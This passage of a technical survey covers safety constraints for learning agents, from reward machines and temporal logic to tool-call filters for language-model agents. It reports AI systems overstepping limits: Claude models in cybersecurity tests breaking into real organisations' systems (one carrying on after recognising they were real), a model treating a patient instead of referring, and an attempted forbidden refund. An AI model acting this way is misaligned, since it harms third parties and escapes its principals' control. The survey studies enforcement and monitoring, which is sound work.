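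| Task | With propositions | With quantifiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visit all yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Visit any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, and never touch lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Visit any blue checkpoint, all yellow ones, number 7, then the goal | None after an hour | 12.8 s |

Only the second task has a prohibition, and the quantifiers made almost no difference there. All the lava cells already shared one label, so there was nothing to compress.

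First-order machines are also easier to reuse. Ardon and colleagues trained a separate policy for each machine state on a map with two yellow checkpoints, then moved to maps with four and six. They kept the machine and the policy for reaching the goal, and retrained only the policy for visiting yellow checkpoints, which was much faster than training from scratch. When they retrained both policies from their old values, the gain was smaller for four checkpoints and marginal for six, so much of the benefit depends on someone knowing which policy needs retraining. An agent with a single policy for the whole machine failed on the new maps.

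The quantifiers cover only the objects in the machine's vocabulary, which comes from the traces the agent has observed. This matters more for duties than for prohibitions. If the labelling function reports harm to a new villager, a program can add the villager to the vocabulary, and "some villager came to harm" is immediately true. But the machine would report that "the agent has rescued every villager" once the agent had rescued every villager in the vocabulary, even though another may be trapped in a cellar the agent hasn't seen. During training, the environment would mark that episode as incomplete and ILASP would revise the machine, but after training the error may go unnoticed.

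Each quantifier also applies to a single fact, so the machine can't track one object across several conditions. The rule "Don't enter a house until its owner has invited you" requires the invitation to come from the owner of that house. With FORM's quantifiers, the machine could check only that somebody had invited the agent somewhere. A correct machine would need to track each invitation separately, which brings back the $2^n$ states.

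### Rules on raw measurements

FORM still needs a labelling function. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, do without one by writing conditions directly on the environment's state variables. If lava occupies one square of the map, a transition could have the condition

$$5 \le x < 6 \ \wedge\ 5 \le y < 6,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the agent's coordinates. The advantage is that the machine works with standard environments, which output only a state and a reward. The agent can also learn the numbers. As in the method of Corazza and colleagues, a solver looks for the smallest machine that fits the recorded rewards, but here it also fills in the boundaries of each box.

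In the tests, agents had to run two sets of errands in an office of 15 by 11 cells, and drive a car up one hill, stop it in the valley and drive it up the opposite hill. They learned optimal policies in the discrete office. With continuous positions, in the office and on the hills, they did well but not optimally. One machine learned for the continuous office misplaced boundaries by up to about 0.002 on a target one unit wide. An error that small wouldn't matter much for lava, but the solver can only place the boundary somewhere between the closest safe and fatal positions the agent has tried.

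These machines have the opposite weakness to FORM. A box of coordinates describes where the lava is on only one map, because the next map will have lava somewhere else. The method also assumes that each number in the state means something. In an image of 84 by 84 pixels, no set of brightness ranges for the 7,056 pixels corresponds to "lava ahead". Someone has to turn the image into objects and positions first, which is most of what a labelling function does.

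### Rules that apply forever

Even with a small reward machine and perfect labels, some rules cannot be learned to a guaranteed standard in a known amount of time, because they use words like "always" and "eventually", which refer to a run that never ends.

Suppose an agent has to choose one of two caves to live in forever, and the rule is that the roof must never fall in. One cave is solid. In the other, the roof has a probability $p > 0$ of falling each day. However small $p$ is, that roof will eventually fall, so the rule holds with probability 1 in the solid cave and 0 in the other. Let the agent observe each cave for a million days before choosing. If $p$ is one in a billion, there is a 99.9% chance that neither roof falls, and the agent can only guess. Observing for longer would help with this $p$, but a small enough $p$ would still leave the agent guessing.

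A standard guarantee, called PAC ("probably approximately correct"), gives in advance a number of samples that is enough for *every* environment of a given size. The caves show why no such number exists here. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that this is impossible for LTL objectives in general, as did Alur and colleagues. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* that the result also applies to objectives based on long-run average reward.

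A deadline removes the problem, and discounting has a similar effect. If the roof only has to hold for 1,000 days, the worse cave fails with a probability of about one in a million, so a wrong guess hardly matters. The agent could also use a known lower limit on $p$, but nobody knows such a limit in an open world. If any roof that can fall did so with a probability of at least 1% per day, 300 days without a collapse would be enough to call a cave solid with 95% confidence.

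Le and colleagues translate any linear temporal logic (LTL) rule into an average-reward problem whose best policies also have the best chance of satisfying the rule. The reward has to depend on the past. In their example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. The reward machine has three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, and gives a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

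For a general rule, the machine tracks an automaton together with the environment. A run that satisfies the rule eventually settles into a set of states where it keeps satisfying the rule. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step there, but only if the agent takes one prescribed action in each state, because the set can also contain loops that break the rule. The construction doesn't require the transition probabilities. The learner can then find the best policy by solving a series of ordinary discounted problems.

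With this translation, an agent can learn an optimal policy for any LTL rule in the limit, which was previously an open problem. However, this doesn't show when the agent has learned it. In the cave example, the agent will eventually settle on the solid cave, but at any given time it may still be wrong. The translation also loses an advantage of reward machines, because its machine takes the environment's states as input as well as the labels, so it grows with the map.

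Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, consider an agent that learns in a single continuous run without resets, which is closer to a physical robot's situation. They prove that learning converges for "absolute liveness" rules, which no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. "Visit the charging pad again and again" and "eventually stop touching lava for good" are such rules, but "never touch lava" is not. Their main results also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. The guarantee therefore covers neither plain prohibitions nor environments where the agent can do permanent damage, although an agent without resets most needs a guarantee in these cases.

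### How many tests are enough

If learning can't guarantee that a rule holds, a designer might test the finished agent instead. Suppose it completes $n$ independent episodes without a violation. The highest violation rate still consistent with this, at 95% confidence, is the $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

An agent that completes 3,000 episodes without breaking a rule could still have a violation rate of 0.1%. At that rate, it would break the rule about 1,000 times in a million episodes. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million episodes without a violation, or 57 years for one robot at 10 minutes per episode.

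Most experiments are much smaller than this. In the tests of Automaton Constrained Q-Learning, the point mass succeeded in all 80 episodes of the task with one goal and one forbidden region. That result is still consistent with a true failure rate of 3.7%, even if we treat the five trained policies as one.

The bound is also an average over the test episodes. If a villager crosses the agent's path in 1% of them, 3,000 episodes contain about 30 such encounters, and observing no harm only bounds the chance of harm *per encounter* at about 10%. A situation that arises in one episode in 10,000 has a 74% chance of never occurring during testing.

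Designers can save a lot of time by starting tests in dangerous situations. If the agent passes 3,000 episodes that begin with a villager in its path, its rate of harm per encounter is below 0.1%. If such encounters occur in 1% of ordinary episodes, they lead to harm in fewer than 0.001% of episodes overall. Showing this with ordinary episodes would take 300,000 of them. However, this method works only for situations the designer has thought of. Further training also changes the policy, so the count has to start again.

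### Learning rules after a surprise

New hazards often come from combinations, such as lava next to a wooden house. A world with 100 kinds of objects and materials has 4,950 pairs, and nobody will check them all.

An agent can try to discover the missing rules itself. Nikonova, Xue and Renz, in *Efficient Open-world Reinforcement Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Autonomous Rule Discovery*, built one that learns from its own deaths:

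1. The agent describes nearby objects by their direction and distance, for example "a car close by to the north".
2. When an action kills it, it stores the description and the action. It ignores combinations that it has seen fewer than 10 times.
3. A logic program called Popper looks for rules that explain the deaths, such as "if a car is close by to the north, don't go up".
4. The agent replaces any action that breaks a rule with a random one that doesn't, and trains its policy to avoid forbidden actions.
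5. If its total reward drops below a set threshold, it assumes that something in the environment has changed, clears its stored deaths and learns new rules.

They tested this by training the agent on one version of a game and then changing the game. In a road-crossing game with 900 altered levels, the agent's performance fell only slightly and soon recovered. The performance of two standard learners dropped sharply in most cases and hadn't recovered after 1,000 episodes. The agent also did better than both on a frozen lake with the holes in new places. In Super Mario Bros, it adapted to new levels faster than the other learners but showed little resilience when it first encountered them.

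In the road-crossing game, the cars changed speed or direction, but the agent still had to avoid them. The new Mario levels had different enemies, objects and layouts. The agent's old rules therefore helped when familiar hazards moved or behaved differently, but helped much less when the hazards could be new.

Nikonova and colleagues acknowledge that the agent considers only the next step and discards its old rules after a change, even if they still apply. The bigger problem for safety is that the agent needs at least 10 deaths to learn each rule. It also learns only from harm to itself. If it burned down a village without losing any reward, its reward would never drop below the threshold, and it would have no deaths to explain.

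### Permit or forbid what no rule covers

In the meantime, the agent needs a default for cases that no rule covers, and nearly all the methods so far permit them. Nikonova and colleagues count an action as safe if it breaks no known rule. Krug and Neider complete a learned machine by adding a transition for every state that no condition covers. This transition leaves the machine where it is and gives zero reward. The automaton for the lava rule does the same in its "anything else" column.

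The alternative is to forbid whatever nobody has approved. For walking, this means replacing $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{lava}$ with a rule such as

$$\mathsf{G}\,(\text{grass} \vee \text{stone} \vee \text{sand}).$$

The automaton is no larger, and an unfamiliar substance now counts as a violation instead of passing unnoticed. But the labelling function, which had to recognise every kind of lava under the first rule, must now avoid mistaking anything dangerous for grass.

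Suppose there are 1,000 things the agent could do to various objects, and 10 of them cause serious harm. The designer has checked 200 at random and found two of the harmful ones. If the agent may do anything that isn't forbidden, eight harmful actions remain available. If it may do only what the designer has approved, it can't do any of those eight, but it also loses 792 harmless actions. A designer who checks the most dangerous-looking actions first will do better under either policy. For a game character, losing most of its abilities is probably worse than an occasional accident, but for a robot working near people, the accident may well be worse.

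Forbidding the unknown has two weaknesses besides the lost abilities. Doing nothing isn't always safe. If the rescue robot refuses to enter unfamiliar water, someone may drown. Approving actions individually also doesn't ensure that their combinations are safe. The designer would approve digging out a stone block because it's harmless nearly everywhere, but the agent could still release the lava behind the block.

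A sensible compromise is to set the default according to how much an action can change the world. The agent could look around and walk on familiar ground without special permission, while digging, burning and building would need approval for the particular circumstances. In Minecraft, it might dig out a block only if it knew what was behind it. This would prevent the flood of lava without a rule about lava, but it would also stop most mining, since miners rarely know what is behind the next block.

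## Constraints on agents built from language models

The choice between permitting and forbidding the unfamiliar also arises for agents that operate software, which can do even more kinds of things than a player in Minecraft. Many of these agents run on a language model, a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The developer gives the model tools, such as functions for sending an email or deleting a file. When the model outputs a tool's name and arguments, a program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and written instructions as input, and its output moves a robot.

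The earlier definitions still apply, but their parts look different:

| | Agent in the grid | Agent with software tools | Robot with a VLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | A move | A tool call or a reply | A short series of movements |
| State | Its cell and its progress | Files, databases, accounts and other people's systems | Rooms, objects and people |
| Observation | Its cell | The text that tools return | Camera images |
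| Typical proposition | "Touching lava" | "The recipient is a relative" | "The knife is about to fall" |
| Labelling function | A lookup on the map | Code that reads the call, or another model | A simulator, or another model |

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats each choice of words as an action in a CMDP. For an agent with tools, it is usually more useful to treat each tool call as an action, because the agent's text doesn't change a file until a tool runs. *AgentBoundary* (2026) does this and treats the environment as partially observed, since the agent sees only what its tools return.

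Some propositions become easier to detect. For example, a program can tell from a tool call that the agent is trying to delete a file named `report`. But the call doesn't show whether anyone still needs the file, so designers often leave such questions to another model.

### Robots trained with a budget

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from PPO-LTL's) used a CMDP to train a simulated household robot to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The robot incurred a cost of 1 at any step where it broke a safety rule. Two of the rules concern the current state and action: the robot must not get stuck in tight corners or touch dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Three depend on earlier events: it must not hit an obstacle it saw earlier but can no longer see, damage fragile things near its target, or make a badly balanced object fall. For these three, it incurred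 the cost at the last step of the sequence that broke the rule. No automaton tracked the sequence, so the policy had to work from a window of recent observations.

They adjusted the multipliers in the usual way and compared the result with FLaRe, which trains for task success alone. Each pair in the table gives the success rate and the average cost per episode.

| Method | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
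| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.85 | 92.8%, 0.37 | 63.7%, 8.08 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, 12.36 | 91.2%, 7.08 | 60.5%, 43.36 |
| FLaRe with costs subtracted from the reward | 75.0%, 4.76 | 91.8%, 7.50 | 45.0%, 18.19 |
| The model before this training | 43.0%, 13.50 | 86.0%, 10.29 | 14.0%, 13.97 |

SafeVLA's total cost over the three tasks was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's, and its success rate was 3 percentage points higher on average. In a separate test of several fixed penalties, none that met the cost limit matched the adaptive multiplier's success rate. This is better evidence for budgets than most of the earlier comparisons. The robot still committed about eight violations per episode on the hardest task.

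To avoid picking an arbitrary number, Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of the cost that FLaRe reached in training, which is about 2.3 for the first task. A less safe baseline would therefore have given a looser limit. When they changed the colours, lighting or materials in the test scenes, or all three together, the average cost on this task was between 2.5 and 3.2, above the budget every time. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for such robots, also found that changes in layout and appearance reduced safety far more than ordinary changes in the wording of instructions.

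The training scenes mattered as much as the constraint. When the same method was used with simple one-room scenes that lacked the special hazards, the cost on the first task was 5.01 instead of 1.85, and success fell to 64.5%. The robot couldn't learn to avoid those hazards because it never incurred their costs in training.

More encouragingly for open worlds, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.20 when Zhang and colleagues gave the robots unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible. FLaRe's rose to 71.68, mostly through repeated collisions. SafeVLA's constrained robot tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop.

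### When another model measures the harm

SafeVLA was trained in a simulator that records every collision. Camera images have no such labels, so Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, get them from a vision-language model. For each image, the model answers five questions with a score from 0 to 1. They concern how close the nearest obstacle is (with a weight of 5), whether the robot is moving towards it (4), whether they are touching (5), how much of the obstacle is hidden (2) and how little room is left (3). An image with scores of 0.8, 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.6 has a severity of

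$$5(0.8) + 4(1) + 5(0) + 2(0.5) + 3(0.6) = 10.8$$

out of 19. A logistic regression converts the severity into a number that is positive for safe images and negative for unsafe ones. To fit it, somebody has to say for each episode whether anything unsafe happened. Every image from an unsafe episode then counts as unsafe, including the harmless ones from before the accident.

A second network uses these numbers to estimate the safety level at the worst future moment, much as in ACQL. Training uses only the task reward where this estimate is above a threshold, and only the safety estimate elsewhere. Despite the method's name, the trained robot has no shield. Tayal and Nambi report 57% lower cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher, averaged over five environments.

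*SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the simulator as well. A video model predicts what the robot's camera would show after each action, and another network predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle. The robot's policy trains on these predicted attempts, so training doesn't require collisions with a real arm. To learn what a collision looks like, the networks still needed 750 simulated collision episodes for each group of tasks.

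The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes several attempts at the same task and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. *SafeDojo* adds a multiplier and a budget of 0.2 for the average predicted risk over the 16 riskiest steps. The main test also included AEGIS, an external filter that corrects the robot's movements. *VLSA* (2025), which introduced AEGIS, argues that training alone leaves safety as a soft objective. The last column of the table is the third column divided by the second.

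| Method | Task completed | Completed without a collision | Share of completions without a collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of collision-free demonstrations | 52.1% | 39.0% | 75% |
| The same with the AEGIS filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 88% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 83% |
| Video model, reward only | 60.6% | 44.9% | 74% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 83% |

SafeDojo beats SafeVLA here by completing more tasks rather than by completing them more cleanly. With obstacles in new positions, the two scored almost the same, at 49.6% and 49.5%. The filter produced the cleanest completions but reduced the robot's successes by more than a third.

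At the checkpoint chosen for use, the predicted risk was 0.101, about half the budget of 0.2. *SafeDojo* cautions that this doesn't establish that the robot meets the original constraint in deployment. In the main test, 11% of attempts completed the task but hit something. The budget had less influence than the multiplier's starting value. On one task, safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6, probably because training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. In a related test, keeping the multiplier fixed instead of adapting it lowered safe success only from 48% to 46%.

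*Safety as a Budget* (2026) identifies two faults that can appear when a model supplies the costs. The first is bias, as with the detector that missed some of the lava. If the scoring model detects only half of the harmful answers, a budget of 5% allows 10% of answers to be harmful.

The second fault comes from GRPO, which divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If the score is $r_i - \lambda c_i$ and all the answers in a group have the same reward, the result is

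$$\frac{-\lambda\,(c_i - \bar c)}{\lambda\,\sigma_c} = -\frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma_c},$$

where $\bar c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's costs. The multiplier has cancelled out, so raising it changes nothing. SafeDojo avoids this by standardising rewards and costs separately before it applies the multiplier.

*Safety as a Budget* also keeps the multiplier outside the division and corrects the scorer with a few hundred labelled answers. The share of harmful answers fell from 8.9% under standard GRPO to 4.8%. The experiment used a model that answers questions about images, not an agent with tools.

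### Constrained training for text agents

*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) tests language models as general practitioners. A small model trained with a constrained version of GRPO was safer than the same model trained with plain GRPO, but it still missed 82.1% of the referrals it should have made. In one example, the model before this training found an irregular mass, diagnosed cancer and treated the patient itself.

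Making a referral is a duty to act, and it has the same problem of delayed costs as the delivery robot's duty to rescue people. The developers also capped the multiplier at 6 to keep training stable. Once the multiplier reaches the cap, the method becomes a fixed penalty, however far the agent exceeds its budget.

Other projects put safety into the reward. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains an agent with tools on a single composite reward for safe tool use, well-judged refusals and resistance to misleading tool results. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) trains a language model to write robot plans and ranks them by outcome. A plan that breaks a safety constraint ranks below one with an action whose preconditions don't hold. Neither method has a separate safety budget.

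None of these training methods uses a reward machine. The GPT-2 test of progressive safeguards comes closest, but that model only classified code. In ARM-FM, a language model writes the reward machine and a separate policy acts.

### Checking tool calls before they run

Apart from AEGIS, all the results so far concern trained behaviour. An external filter leaves the model unchanged and, like a shield, checks each tool call before it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing the filter's rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before any bank transfer (trigger), a rule can test whether the recipient is a family member (check) and, if not, ask the user to confirm (response). The filter can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or tell the model which rule it was about to break and let it try again.

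Wang and colleagues tested the filter on an agent that received 25 types of risky programming requests. By their counts, the agent wrote code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The reported figure of "over 90%" probably leaves out two types of request where the code turned out not to contain the flaw in question, since the share without them is 91%. They also inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one in six flags was false.

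Before the filter was added, a simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. The filter reduced this to zero, but success on safe tasks also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule let the robot pour water only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants, so pouring onto unfamiliar objects was forbidden by default. *AgentBoundary* counts this kind of loss separately, as cases where the agent refused or stopped even though a safe action was available.

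Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the results show that a filter can block hazards somebody has described. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the household rules from a few examples, they caught 71% of new hazards. (A table gives 95.56% as the share caught, but the abstract describes this figure as precision, the share of alarms that were correct.)

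### A rule about backups

Suppose the rule is "never delete a file before a backup succeeds". In LTL, it has the same form as the corrected lava rule:

$$(\neg\text{delete}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{backup}) \ \vee\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{delete}.$$

The automaton needs one state for "no backup yet", one for "backup succeeded" and a rejecting state. These states don't record which file the agent backed up, so one successful backup permits every later deletion. The rule has to check that the backup and deletion calls name the same file. It should also check that nobody has edited the file since the backup.

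Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a filter called Agent-C that can express all this. In its rule language, the full version would look roughly like this:

```
before(
  delete_file(path=p), True,
  f:backup_file(path=p),
  output(f) == "success" &&
  state(unchanged_since_backup(p)) == true
)
```

Before any deletion of a file `p`, there must be an earlier backup call `f` for the same file. That call must have reported success, and the file must be unchanged since then. The last condition looks at the file system, because the list of earlier calls wouldn't show an edit by another person. The three versions of the rule give different answers:

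| The agent tries to delete | What happened before | Any backup | Backup of this file | Current backup of this file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `report` | Its backup failed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| `notes` | The backup of `report` succeeded | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| `report` | Its backup succeeded, then a colleague edited it | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| `report` | A new backup succeeded | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

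A filter on tool calls doesn't have to look ahead when a rule only forbids certain calls, such as deleting a file. The agent can always obey such a rule by not making the call, whereas an agent beside lava may slip into it. Checking one call at a time therefore works as well as solving a whole game. A rule that imposes a duty, such as "once you have cancelled a booking, make a new one", does require looking ahead, because the agent may cancel when no other seats are left. *MENTOR* (2026) uses a game for tool calls, and the agent's position in it determines which calls are unsafe and which make progress. The decisions follow fixed rules, but a language model turns the task description and tool results into the events those rules refer to, so its errors can make the decisions wrong.

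The backup rule depends on labels too. If the agent can run its own code, it can destroy a file by overwriting it, and a rule that checks for `delete_file` won't detect this. The backup tool might also report success after saving an empty copy.

Agent-C checks a call while the model is writing it. A solver tests whether adding the call to the trace would break a rule. If so, Agent-C makes the model rewrite that part of the call, or the whole call if the model's provider doesn't expose token probabilities. Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. In the table, "conformance" measures how well the agents kept to the rules, and "utility" is the share of tasks they completed without breaking one.

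| Model | Conformance without a filter | With Agent-C | Utility without a filter | With Agent-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Models with public weights averaged 38% conformance without a filter, 74% with a language model as the judge, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Instructions alone did not ensure conformance. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to an account that the policy in its instructions ruled out.

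The design guarantees the 100% figure, provided that the tools report their state correctly. The figure shows that the software enforces its rules, but it doesn't show that those rules cover every harm. The rise in utility is less surprising than it looks, because a task completed by breaking a rule counts as a failure.

### Staying within an authorised scope

The backup rule specifies the actions it covers. The rule "Stay within the systems you are authorised to use" is shorter but does not, which makes it much harder to turn into propositions. Breaking it can also harm people who have nothing to do with the task.

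Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of whether its Claude models could break into fictional companies' computers and find a hidden piece of text. In six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, a model had gained access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations. The instructions set no limits on where to look and described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

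The three models involved responded differently to signs that the systems were real. The oldest recognised this and carried on. Another considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest stopped, though later than Anthropic would have wanted. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, and said it was discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the public versions' external filters, which Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour.

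A perfect monitor for the written instructions might have found nothing wrong, because they contained no rule about scope. With $x$ standing for any computer system, such a rule could be

$$\mathsf{G}\ \forall x\,\big(\text{reaches}(x) \rightarrow \text{authorised}(x)\big).$$

It needs no memory, so its automaton is as simple as the one for "never touch lava". The difficulty is in the labels:

| Proposition | Where the answer could come from | What can go wrong |
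| --- | --- | --- |
| The action reaches system $x$ | A network filter outside the model | Two systems can share a name, as a fictional company and a real website did in one incident |
| Somebody with the right to do so has authorised the use of $x$ | A list that people write and keep up to date | Nobody writes the list, or it is out of date |
| The action will affect systems other than $x$ | A prediction of its consequences | In one incident, the effects spread to 15 systems that the model had not targeted |

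The rule deliberately leaves out whether $x$ is real. A model can't easily tell this from inside a test, since good tests look realistic. Suppose a model's instructions make it 99.9% sure that everything around it is simulated. If breaking into a real system has a cost of 1, the model's expected cost for a break-in is 0.001, within a budget of 0.01. A model that had learned to respect that budget perfectly could therefore still attack a real company. A filter that compares each destination with the list would block the attack regardless of what the model believed.

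Forbidding anything unfamiliar also interferes less with the agent's task here than in Minecraft, because a test involves a few known machines and the agent doesn't need to reach any others. An agent that does research on the open web can't rely on such a short list. Its designer would have to authorise kinds of action, for example by allowing it to read public pages but not to log in or publish anything, and the filter would have to recognise each kind correctly on sites that nobody has checked.
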